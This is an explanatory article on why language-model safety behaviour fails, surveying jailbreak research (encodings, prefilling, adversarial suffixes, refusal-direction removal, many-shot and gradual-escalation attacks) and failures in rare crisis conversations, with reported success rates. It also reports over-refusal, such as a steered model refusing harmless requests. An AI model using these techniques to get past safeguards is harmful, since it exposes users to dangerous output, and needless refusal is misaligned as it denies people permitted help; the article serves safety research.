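# How AI Safety Behaviour Fails: Adversarial Prompts, Rare High-Stakes Inputs, and How to Tell the Failures Apart

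## What safety behaviour is, and the two ways an input can defeat it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer these models to the public as assistants, which answer questions, write code and talk with people about their lives. An assistant's safety behaviour is what it does to avoid causing serious harm, such as declining to explain how to make a nerve agent or responding with care to someone in a suicidal crisis. This works most of the time. It usually fails because someone searched for an input that defeats it, or because ordinary use eventually produced a rare, high-stakes input that the model handled badly.

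### The parts of a deployed system

An assistant starts out as a pretrained model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The network learns a good deal of chemistry from this, but nothing in the process teaches it to withhold any. Further training turns it into an assistant, and the part called safety training teaches it to refuse harmful requests and act carefully. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of training Claude, the company's model, to refuse questions about producing biological or chemical weapons. Refusing isn't always the careful response, though. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes work with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, on conversations about self-harm, where a model that refuses to engage at all may fail the user.

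A business that builds a product on the model usually writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. The business and the user may want different things, so developers rank the instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a scheme that gives every instruction an authority level and includes a small set of hard rules that neither businesses nor users can override. The model should generally insult a user who asks for it for fun, but it should refuse to help a user with a bomb. The model has to apply this ranking itself, so the hard rules hold only as reliably as training has made it follow them.

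Safety classifiers are detectors, separate from the model, that scan inputs, outputs or internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs) and can block or reroute an exchange. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models and runs several at once, each watching for a particular kind of harm. When one flags an exchange, the company can add instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation to steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. Classifiers also flag harmless requests. Refusing or blocking a harmless request is called an over-refusal, and Anthropic reported a 0.38% increase in refusal rates from one version of its classifiers.

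Account monitoring is the slowest layer. Staff and software look across many conversations for patterns that no single exchange would reveal, and the company can then warn a user or close the account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which covers the safeguards around a model with strong hacking abilities, describes a variation in which accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk get a model that refuses a broader range of requests.

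The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this stacking of safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring defence-in-depth. Safeguards are stacked because each layer misses some failures. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rulebook for its models, acknowledges that model behaviour alone cannot deal with every risk. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves roughly one request in twelve for the classifiers and monitoring to catch. A model failure becomes a system failure only if these other layers miss it too, so any failure rate needs to be labelled as describing either the model or the whole system.

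### The chance that an input gets a bad response

A language model doesn't store one fixed answer to each input. It builds a reply piece by piece, normally drawing each piece at random from a weighted set of options, so the same message can get a different reply every time. Whether an input "works" is therefore a question of probability. The elicitation probability of an input x, or p(x), is the chance that one sampled response to x shows the unwanted behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define it as an average:

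p(x) = E[ 1 if the response to x shows the behaviour, 0 if it does not ]

where the average runs over all the responses the model might give to that one fixed input.

A judge, either a person or another model, has to decide which responses count as bad, and needs different standards for different inputs. A helpful response is bad when the input asks for weapon instructions, but a flat refusal may be bad when the input is a message from a person in crisis.

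Values of p(x) that look like zero are often positive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 openly harmful requests, with no trickery in the wording, to five open, safety-trained models. When each model always took its most probable next piece of text, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests and Olmo-3-7B to 0.3%. When the researchers instead drew 10,000 random replies to every request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful reply from Llama and 17.9% from Olmo.

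Some of that rise could come from mistakes by the judge, which in this experiment was another language model. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would, by itself, mark about 63% of requests as having a harmful reply. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge's error rate was well under that, at least on Olmo's replies, so the bulk of Llama's 74% is probably real. (Drawing 10,000 replies per request is expensive, and cheaper ways of estimating p(x) exist.)

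### Two quantities: expected harm and worst reachable harm

How much harm follows from a given p(x) depends on who chooses the inputs.

In ordinary use nobody chooses them with harm in mind. They arrive with whatever frequencies people's jobs and troubles happen to produce. The input distribution, D(x), records how often each input occurs in a given deployment. Let N be the number of conversations, and let h(x) be the harm done when the model responds badly to x. Then

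expected harm = N × Σ D(x) p(x) h(x)

where the sum runs over every possible input. Each input counts in proportion to how often it turns up.

An attacker picks the input, so D(x) drops out. The sum drops out too, because one good input is enough:

worst reachable harm = the largest p(x) h(x) among the inputs the attacker can find within the attack budget

The attack budget is the money, time, queries and access that the attacker is assumed to have. Without that limit the quantity would be close to useless, because for any current model there is probably some possible input that would make it behave terribly. A jailbreak is an input built to make a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The most valuable kind for an attacker is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks most harmful requests in a domain (testers differ on how many requests count as "most"). Anthropic's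 *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* treats universal jailbreaks as the greatest risk of real-world harm because an attacker can reuse one discovery many times.

Both formulas are simplifications. Treating h(x) as one number ignores that some bad replies to the same message are much worse than others. The attack formula describes a single attempt, but an attacker who can recognise success can try again. With k independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so an input with p = 0.01 has about a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 tries and about a 95% chance within 300. A person in crisis, however, may send the message once and act on whatever comes back.

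It's easy to confuse p(x) with the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack works within a stated number of tries. Anthropic reports that its first classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. That 4.4% is a rate over many attempts, so it would be the same whether every jailbreak worked on 4.4% of tries or a few always worked and the rest never did. The attacker has a jailbreak that works reliably only in the second case.

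Jones and colleagues draw nearly the same line between the two quantities, but leave out the harm term. Their *aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one of n queries, each answered once, produces the behaviour:

1 − (1 − p(x₁)) (1 − p(x₂)) … (1 − p(xₙ))

Their *worst-query risk* is the largest p(x) among the same n queries. It slightly underestimates the risk from a real attacker, because the queries come from a fixed distribution, whereas an attacker learns from each failed attempt and adjusts the next one.

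Aggregate risk also differs from an expected count. Angell and colleagues give the case of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply. That averages one harmful reply a day, but the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%.

### A worked example

An assistant might receive either of two inputs. Input A is an odd string of characters that nobody types by chance, and the model responds badly to it 90% of the time. Input B is a message from someone in crisis, worded in a way that comes up once in a million conversations, and the model responds badly to it 5% of the time.

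| | Input A (odd string) | Input B (crisis message) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected occurrences in a billion ordinary conversations | 0 | 1,000 |
| Expected failures in those conversations | 0 | 50 |
| Expected failures if one person sends it 1,000 times on purpose | 900 | 50 |

B causes all of the harm until someone finds A, which that person can then repeat at will.

Ordinary testing would probably miss both. A random sample of 1,000 conversations has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing B, and about a one-in-20,000 chance of showing it go wrong. That sample size is realistic, since Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day in deployment. No sample of ordinary traffic, of any size, would contain A. People deliberately attacking the model might well find A, but they could read B, send it a few times, get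 sensible replies and move on.

Halving the failure probability also has different effects in the two cases. If the developer halves p(B), about 25 people per billion conversations get a better response. Halving p(A) achieves almost nothing, because the attacker then needs 2.2 tries per success on average instead of 1.1. To stop an attacker who can retry, the developer has to lower p(A) until the number of tries needed exceeds the attacker's budget or is high enough for monitoring to detect the account.

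The two quantities are connected. If the person who found A posts it on a forum and thousands of people try it, D(A) is no longer zero, and A starts to contribute to expected harm.

### Where the distinction comes from

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, came at the problem from the side of stakes. In *Low stakes alignment* he calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour counts, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Mistakes are then cheap, and the developer can learn from them as they happen. He also gives a formal version. Suppose the system makes T decisions, no single decision can matter by more than ρ, and k is the lag before the developer can train on what has happened. The goal is a total loss, compared with a well-aligned model, of order

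ρ k √T

Because √T grows more slowly than T, the loss per decision shrinks towards zero the longer the system runs. But the bound is useful only when ρk, the damage that can occur before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. If one reply can contribute to a death, ρ is large, and retraining next month is too late to help that person. Christiano therefore splits alignment into a low-stakes part and a part about handling catastrophes, and says he can cleanly define only the first. In earlier posts about worst-case guarantees, he argued that good average performance on the training distribution is not enough for powerful systems, since they may still fail on new inputs or with small probability.

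In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits this breakdown to Christiano. Ziegler's team at Redwood Research turned it into an experimental setting. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) set the goal of a model that performs its task well on average and also avoids even a single catastrophic failure in deployment. They name three sources of such failures: a shift to a new domain, adversaries, and low probability without any shift. Attacks and rare accidents therefore both fall on the catastrophe side of Christiano's breakdown, and separating them requires a further distinction.

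*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) had made that distinction a year earlier, putting "black swans", meaning rare and extreme events, under one heading and adversaries under another. Nobody designed the black-swan examples to cause trouble. A self-driving car has to stop at stop signs, but it will sooner or later meet one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Adversaries craft their inputs to deceive.

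Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that the two areas might be unified, since a system hardened against a deliberate worst case may cope better with an accidental one. The Redwood experiment is a small test of this idea. The team trained a classifier to filter out story continuations in which a character gets hurt, had people attack it, and retrained it on the attacks that worked. Contractors without special tools needed 20 minutes on average to find a failure in the original classifier and 44 in the hardened one. On ordinary stories, each classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious examples. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that the training did not affect performance on ordinary data. That seems right for large effects, but two misses are far too few to show whether the rate of rare failures halved or doubled, so the experiment provides little evidence for or against unification.

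### Rare and high-stakes are separate properties

Many rare inputs are harmless, such as a request for a limerick about drainage law, and many high-stakes inputs are common, such as questions about drug doses. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (2024) also separates rarity from stakes. It argues that black swans, disasters that catch people out, can arise even in an unchanging environment when people misjudge how likely an event is and how much is at stake in it. A developer could know exactly how often a certain kind of message arrives and still have no idea how much harm a wrong reply would do.

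The difficult inputs are both rare and high-stakes, meaning that they are uncommon in ordinary use and a wrong response can do grave harm. Developers see common high-stakes inputs in testing and can train on them, and they can wait for complaints about rare, trivial ones. Neither approach works for a rare high-stakes input. Attack strings like A are also uncommon and dangerous, but a failure is adversarial when someone searched for an input that causes it. Strange text alone doesn't show this, because a confused or desperate person can type something very odd without intending an attack.

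How rare an input is also depends on where the model is deployed. A message that reaches a coding assistant once in a million conversations might reach a mental-health app every hour, so the app's developer would have thousands of chances to see the model respond badly to it.

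## Why safety training gives way to adversarial prompts

An attacker wants an input with a high elicitation probability, and researchers who search for such inputs usually find them. It is less clear why so many remain after safety training. Explanations focus on what training rewards, the wording of the model's replies, or the activations inside the network.

### Two hypotheses from 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two hypotheses that researchers still use. One is that safety training can fail because of competing objectives. Developers train an assistant to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and these goals usually agree. An attacker can write a request that makes them conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing text that fits badly with what came before. Safety training doesn't necessarily make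 the model put safety first in these cases. The objective that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an ancestor of GPT-4, included terms that penalised the model for drifting away from its pretrained version, so the same training that taught it to refuse also discouraged it from changing.

The other hypothesis is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand and answer a request in an unusual encoding or format because nobody trained it to refuse requests in that form.

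Wei and colleagues tested 30 attack methods, most of them based on these two ideas, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 harmful requests, drawn mainly from the developers' safety testing, and labelled the replies by hand. With no attack, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude answered none.

Two comparisons on GPT-4, each using 32 requests, test the competing-objectives explanation. Instructions that ruled out the usual ways of refusing got harmful answers to eight requests (25%), while inverted instructions got none. Telling the model to begin with a compliant phrase worked on seven requests (22%), compared with two (6%) for a neutral greeting. Chance could plausibly explain the second difference.

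The evidence for mismatched generalization is more striking. Encoding the request and asking for an encoded answer worked on 34% of requests for GPT-4 and 38% for Claude. It worked on only 3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly because the weaker model couldn't understand the encoding, so GPT-4's greater ability made it more vulnerable to this attack.

Combining simple techniques worked far better than using them singly. The strongest combination succeeded on 94% of the 32 requests for GPT-4 and 81% for Claude. On a larger set of 317 requests that the researchers had not looked at while designing the attacks, it succeeded on 93% for GPT-4 and 87% for Claude. Claude refused every role-play attack, including one that worked on 75% of requests for GPT-4, and it even refused a harmless request wrapped in the same role-play. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks worked on Claude.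 Any training Claude had received against role-play seems to have given it little protection against other kinds of attack.

These success rates were measured on models from 2023 and are weak evidence about current ones. The hypotheses are also hard to confirm. Wei and colleagues had no access to the training data of GPT-4 or Claude, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. Many attacks draw on both hypotheses, so a success is often consistent with either. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the pair a "prominent hypothesis" and described the specific reasons for failure as insufficiently understood.

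### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A more measurable explanation came from examining the models' replies. Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, and it began 96.1% of its replies with one of two stock refusal phrases.

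The pretrained version of the same model, which had no safety training, had a harmful-reply rate of 68.6%. Forcing its replies to begin with a short refusal phrase cut that rate to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Google's Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Refusals are common in ordinary writing, and a pretrained model has already learned to continue them. Safety training can therefore reduce harmful replies by changing only which first few tokens the model produces, without changing how it continues from them.

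To check whether real models had taken it, Qi and colleagues fed harmful answers to the pretrained and safety-trained versions and compared their predictions for each successive token:

D(k) = KL( P_trained(token k | request, earlier tokens) ‖ P_pretrained(token k | request, earlier tokens) )

KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In both Llama and Gemma, D(k) was high for the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much lower afterwards, which means the safety-trained model's later predictions were nearly the same as the pretrained model's.

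The danger is easy to see if one splits up the probability of a harmful reply:

P(harmful reply) = P(its first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

Training can push the product almost to zero by shrinking only the first factor. The second factor, which determines what happens if an attacker gets past the opening, then stays close to 1.

One way to get past safety training is prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. Anyone running an open model can do this, and some companies have offered it as a feature for developers. Qi and colleagues used prefilling to test whether shallow training causes this weakness. If it does, deeper training should reduce it, so they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer begins and then breaks off into a refusal, along with harmless examples to preserve its usefulness.

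| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after deeper training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefilling 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

An adversarial suffix is a string, usually gibberish, found by automated search and added to the end of a request. The search typically looks for strings that make the model likely to begin its reply by complying, so Qi and colleagues count suffixes among the attacks that exploit shallow safety training. But deeper training only halved the success rate of suffix attacks on this benchmark, while it nearly eliminated the success of prefilling attacks. Either the deeper training was incomplete or suffixes also work in some other way.

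The sampling result fits the earlier finding that sampling thousands of replies to a plain harmful request often produces at least one harmful reply. If safety depends mainly on how a reply opens, randomly sampling a bad opening can be enough to make the rest of the reply harmful.

### Why training leaves later tokens alone

Qi and colleagues attribute this weakness to the training examples. People who write example replies for a model don't start giving bomb instructions and then refuse. When a model is trained on its own replies instead, nearly all of them open with a refusal, so training almost never penalises what the model would write after a harmful opening.

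Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, looked for a cause in how training updates the model. A model learns by small corrections, called gradients, that make the desired token at each position more likely. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive corrections from many positions. Bach and colleagues argue that late tokens contribute mostly to their own prediction and produce weaker corrections.

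Their evidence that preferences from pretraining survive safety training is stronger than their evidence that weak gradients are the cause. In Llama-3.1-8B, the divergence from the pretrained model fell from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at later ones. When they penalised, at each step of writing, the tokens that the pretrained model favoured more than the safety-trained one did, the success rate of a short prefilling attack dropped from 47.5% to 0.2%. The leftover preferences clearly matter, but this doesn't show that weak gradients left them there. Most of the leftover tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words, so they also don't simply reflect harmful knowledge that training missed.

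In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave a rival account based on predictability. A language model tends to continue text in the direction it is already going, which they call autoregressive consistency. Once a refusal has begun, the pretrained model can already predict much of the rest, so training has little left to correct.

When a model is trained to produce a token to which it gives probability p, the loss is −log p, and the correction to the model's output scores is roughly proportional to 1 − p. If the first token of a refusal starts at p = 0.01, it gets a correction of about 0.99, while a later token at p = 0.99 gets about 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove more generally that if the pretrained model is nearly certain of every token after some point, training mainly changes its predictions for the tokens before that point.

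Real models are less certain than the theorem assumes. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements on two Llama models support only a weaker version of the assumption, and they count a probability of around 0.5 as high for open-ended text. At 0.5, the correction is still half its maximum size. Corrections from different examples also cancel out where the model's probabilities already match the data, so later tokens could change less than this figure suggests. The theorem explains why later tokens might change less, but not, by itself, why they would hardly change at all.

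The two accounts differ on how easily a model should learn an unexpected token late in a reply. Such a token should be hard to learn if lateness itself weakens learning, but easy if predictability is the problem, because the model assigned it a low probability. Qi and colleagues made artificial examples in which an abrupt refusal appears as many as 100 tokens into a harmful answer, and training on 256 of them was enough to change the model considerably. This favours the predictability account, although the experiment wasn't designed to separate the two.

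Lyu and colleagues also questioned whether depth is the right target. They let a refusal run for a random number of tokens, inserted a short harmful passage and had the model continue. Both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it returned to the harmful answer more than 75% of the time, which shows that a refusal already under way provides little protection against a change of direction. Training Llama on refusals that follow a harmful opening reduced the success rate of prefilling to 3.8–20.9%, depending on the length of the harmful text, but the model still failed 18.4–34.3% of the time when the harmful passage came in the middle of a refusal. Training directly on such interruptions lowered that to 2.7–5.9%. The attacker has to be able to write inside the model's reply, so the attack mainly threatens open models.

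The training method also affects how shallow a model's safety behaviour is. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to favour good replies over bad ones, with a version that introduces the examples in stages. Across three models, the staged version raised average suppression of unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess the user's intent and commit to a decision before answering, which spread the effect of safety training over the whole assessment. Overwriting that decision could still make the reply safer or less safe, so the early commitment kept a lot of influence even though the model deliberated first.

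### A direction for refusal

The same failure looks different from inside the network. As a model reads and writes, each layer holds a long list of numbers for every token. A direction is a particular pattern across those numbers, which can be strongly present, weakly present or absent. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one that controls refusal:

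r = (average activations on harmful requests) − (average activations on harmless requests)

They tested 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used 128 requests of each kind to compute candidates for r at different layers and at the positions between the end of the request and the start of the reply. They kept the candidate that worked best on separate requests.

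Removing this direction from the activations greatly reduced refusals of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. With it added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous. Together, these results show that the direction helps cause refusal rather than merely accompanying it. Removing it barely changed general ability. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 scored 79.8% on a broad knowledge test with the direction removed, compared with 79.9% for the unmodified model.

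The direction doesn't account for all of a model's caution. When the direction was removed from the largest Llama-2 model, the model gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of a set of test requests with the developer's default system prompt in place, against 62.9% with no system prompt. Qwen models showed no such gap. The Llama-2 models had some other way to produce safe answers, at least when instructed to in the system prompt.

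Arditi and colleagues then examined how an adversarial suffix affects the direction, using Qwen 1.8B and a single suffix. On harmful requests, the direction was strongly present just before the reply began, and it remained so when the researchers added random text of the same length. With the adversarial suffix, it dropped to about the level seen on harmless requests. Attention heads determine which earlier tokens the model draws on at each step, and the eight heads that had contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This suggests how gibberish can switch off a refusal, but one suffix on one very small model can't establish that suffixes in general work this way.

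Later studies found more than one direction that controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. A cone is a family of directions, any of which can control refusal. This is compatible with the original experiment, which showed that one direction was enough to control refusal but didn't rule out others. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, from safety refusals to admissions that the model lacks some ability. The directions differed, but steering along any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper's explanation is that the directions share a core, while extra features for each category shape how the refusal reads.

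Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises a 2025 experiment by Zhao and colleagues that found separate directions for the two, with harmfulness represented at the end of the user's request and refusal just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. In those cases, the failure came between detecting the harm and refusing the request.

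### Pressure that builds inside a conversation

The input x in the elicitation probability p(x) is the model's entire context, including earlier messages and the model's replies to them. An attacker can therefore build up a dangerous input gradually.

In many-shot prompting, the attacker fills a single long message with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then adds a real request at the end. Language models are good at picking up patterns from examples, so the model may comply with the real request too. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this family of attacks as working through pattern completion and succeeding more often when the examples are more numerous and of higher quality. The model's maximum prompt length limits how many examples the attacker can include.

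Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that the effect follows a power law up to hundreds of examples. If p is the probability that the model gives to a harmful reply after n examples, then approximately

−log p = C n^(−α)

where C and α are positive constants that depend on the model and the task. With invented values of C = 10 and α = 0.5, p is about 0.005% after one example, 8% after 16 and 54% after 256. A test with a handful of examples would make that model look safe.

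Anil and colleagues also found that ordinary safety training mostly raised C and left α roughly unchanged. In the invented case, doubling C quadruples the number of examples the attacker needs to reach the same p. This is a real obstacle when prompts must be short, but a minor one when a model accepts prompts as long as several books.

In gradual escalation, the attacker opens with an innocent topic and moves towards the harmful one in small steps over several turns, so a filter that checks one message at a time may find nothing to flag. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports that Crescendo, an escalation method published by Russinovich and colleagues in 2024, succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 10% to 20% for simple role-play and 5% to 15% for encodings. These figures come from different studies of different models,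 and success also rises with the number of tries, so the ranking is only rough.

Autoregressive consistency offers a plausible reason why escalation works. Each compliant reply becomes part of the text that the model continues, and a refusal fits that text less well than it would have fitted at the start. It is also possible that safety training contains too few long conversations, which would make escalation a case of mismatched generalization. The success rates can't distinguish these, and both could be true. (Safe behaviour can also weaken over a long conversation when nobody is attacking.)

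### Tests of how far safety training carries over

Shida and colleagues revisited mismatched generalization with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons about whether a request is safe before it answers. They combined an educational framing, an expert role and a side task, and reported that the attack success rate rose from 14.3% with a single technique to 71.4% with all three.

The result is weaker than those percentages suggest, because they correspond to one and five of seven categories of harm, although the test used 70 prompts. The breakdown gives a figure for only one of the three techniques on its own, so it doesn't show that each fails alone. The educational framing and the side task together worked as well as all three. Shida and colleagues argue that the extra work overloads the model, leaving too few resources for its safety reasoning, but they didn't measure that reasoning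 to check. The result agrees with the 2023 experiments, in which combinations also worked better than their parts, and it suggests that teaching a model to reason about safety hasn't removed the problem in at least one small model.

Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, ran a more direct test using harmful requests phrased as unfinished sentences, which a model tends to complete before it refuses. They tested open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Every model was more vulnerable to unfinished requests than to complete ones, though newer models did better on both.

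The researchers sorted the unfinished phrasings into nine types and trained a Llama model to refuse immediately on three of them. The model's refusals improved substantially on one of the three, hardly changed on the other two, and got slightly worse on most of the types left out of training. The protection also did not carry over to new areas of harmful content. The model appears to have learned to refuse when it saw a distinctive phrase, without learning what made the requests dangerous.

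Two further results suggest that the training conflicted with the models' existing tendencies. The Llama model improved more on complete requests than on the unfinished ones it had trained on, and Kim and colleagues think that the abrupt refusals conflicted with its tendency to finish sentences coherently. Qwen3-4B, which tends to steer harmful requests towards a safe reading and seldom refuses outright, produced more harmful text after the same training. Competing objectives can therefore cause a failure of generalization.

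Protection also varies between model families. Wu and colleagues compared DeepSeek's models with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 510 harmful behaviours and seven attack methods. DeepSeek's models partly resisted some automated attacks but were more vulnerable to manually written ones, while GPT-4 Turbo was more consistent. The models differ in many ways besides safety training, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

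None of these studies tested the most capable models of 2026, known as frontier models. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 were frontier models when Wei and colleagues attacked them, but the recent experiments used small or medium-sized open models, which outsiders can retrain and inspect. The direct evidence on shallow training comes mostly from models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The refusal direction has been tested in models of up to 72 billion, and Arditi and colleagues warn that their finding may not extend to proprietary systems. OpenAI's jailbreak tests of Astra show that some attacks still get past a frontier model's training, but not why. It remains unknown whether frontier models are protected as narrowly as the small ones. A company could find out by training a model against some classes of attack and testing it on the others.

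### Which explanations compete

The shallow-training and refusal-direction explanations probably describe much of the same event. Arditi and colleagues measured the refusal direction just before the first token of the reply, where the model is about to begin either a refusal or an answer. If a suffix suppresses the direction there, the model is less likely to start refusing, and once it has started to answer, it tends to keep answering. The competing-objectives explanation describes the same event in terms of training. Wei and colleagues had already argued that, after a compliant opening, the pretraining objective strongly favours continuing over an abrupt reversal.

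*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) connects the two levels more directly. It examined what happens when someone inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn partway through a harmful answer. The activations at that marker distinguished harmful text from harmless text, and did so more clearly the longer the answer had run. The answer's ordinary tokens carried a much weaker signal. A model can therefore have usable information that its answer is harmful and still continue it. This fits poorly with the idea that shallow training leaves the model unable to recognize harm later in a reply, and better with the idea that the model fails to act on what it represents.

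The two explanations for why later tokens change so little compete, since one attributes it to the tokens' position and the other to their predictability. The proposed remedies also compete. One extends refusals deeper into the reply, and the other trains the model to break off from harmful text wherever it appears. The interruption experiments support the second remedy for the small models on which Lyu and colleagues tested it.

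Competing objectives and mismatched generalization can occur together in one model, and even in one attack. For a particular jailbreak, researchers can check whether the model still represents the request as harmful. If it does, further training to recognise harm is unlikely to help much. If it doesn't, safety training has probably not generalized to that kind of input. The check is imperfect because a model might represent a request in an unfamiliar encoding as harmful without connecting that to refusal, which would also be a failure of generalization. It also requires access to the model's activations, which outside researchers rarely have for the most widely used systems.

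## Why models fail people in rare, high-stakes conversations

People who aren't trying to get around a model's safety training can still run into the gaps that attackers look for. The model may respond badly to a person in crisis if their message mentions the danger only in passing or comes after hours of conversation. Most of the evidence on these failures comes from conversations with people who may be suicidal and from descriptions of medical emergencies.

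### How often crisis conversations occur

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, or about 1,500 per million, have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Around 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, so a random sample of 1,000 messages would probably contain none.

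These estimates are rough, because detectors for rare events produce many false alarms. Suppose 500 in a million messages show suicidal thoughts, and a detector catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would find 495 real cases, along with about 10,000 false ones. If the false-alarm rate were 1.05% instead, there would be about 500 more false flags, as many as there are real cases. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures considerably.

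One message in 2,000 is still common enough to train on. The particular situations within that group are much rarer. A developer can easily anticipate a plain statement of suicidal intent, but not a question about medication from someone who mentioned a bereavement 40 messages earlier.

### What training rewards

A model has little chance to learn about situations that hardly appear in its training. Even when they do appear, ordinary training gives them little weight, because it tries to raise an average:

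average score = Σ D_train(x) r(x)

Here D_train(x) is how often input x occurs in training, and r(x) is the expected score of the model's response to it. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and a change to the model raises the average by 0.001 but makes the model fail every time on a crisis message that makes up one in a million training examples. The failure lowers the average by at most 0.000001, so the change looks like a clear improvement. Developers can add more examples of the crisis message or give it extra weight if they have thought of it.

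Rewarding correct answers can also make a model too relaxed about emergencies. Suppose someone's symptoms leave a 30% chance that they need a hospital now and a 70% chance that tomorrow will do. "Tomorrow" is right more often. But if q is the chance of an emergency, M is the harm from missing one and V is the cost of a needless visit, the better advice is to go now whenever

q > V / (V + M)

If M is 50 times V, going is the better choice whenever the risk is above about 2%. A model trained only to pick the most likely category would get this case wrong and still score well on accuracy.

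Outsiders can't inspect the training of commercial models to see how much these effects matter. The results of OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 are indirect evidence. OpenAI built three sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations each and had an automated judge check whether the replies met its written standards. Clinicians separately rated about 1,800 replies and compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o.

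| Area | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Compliance before update | Compliance after update | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Psychosis, mania and related conditions | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance on the model | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% | 42% |

Suicide had long been a target of OpenAI's safety training, and it had the highest score before the update. OpenAI was only then adding the other two areas to its standard tests, and their scores jumped after it trained on them. This fits the idea that the earlier model could have responded well but had too little training in those areas.

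The size of the improvement is less trustworthy. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* explains that the company built the new tests around cases in which existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Almost any change to a model would raise its score on a set of its own past failures. The smaller improvements that clinicians found are probably a better guide, although the clinicians also rated difficult conversations. OpenAI also estimates that non-compliant replies about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% in real use. The failure rates of 23% before the update and 9% after it do not describe ordinary traffic.

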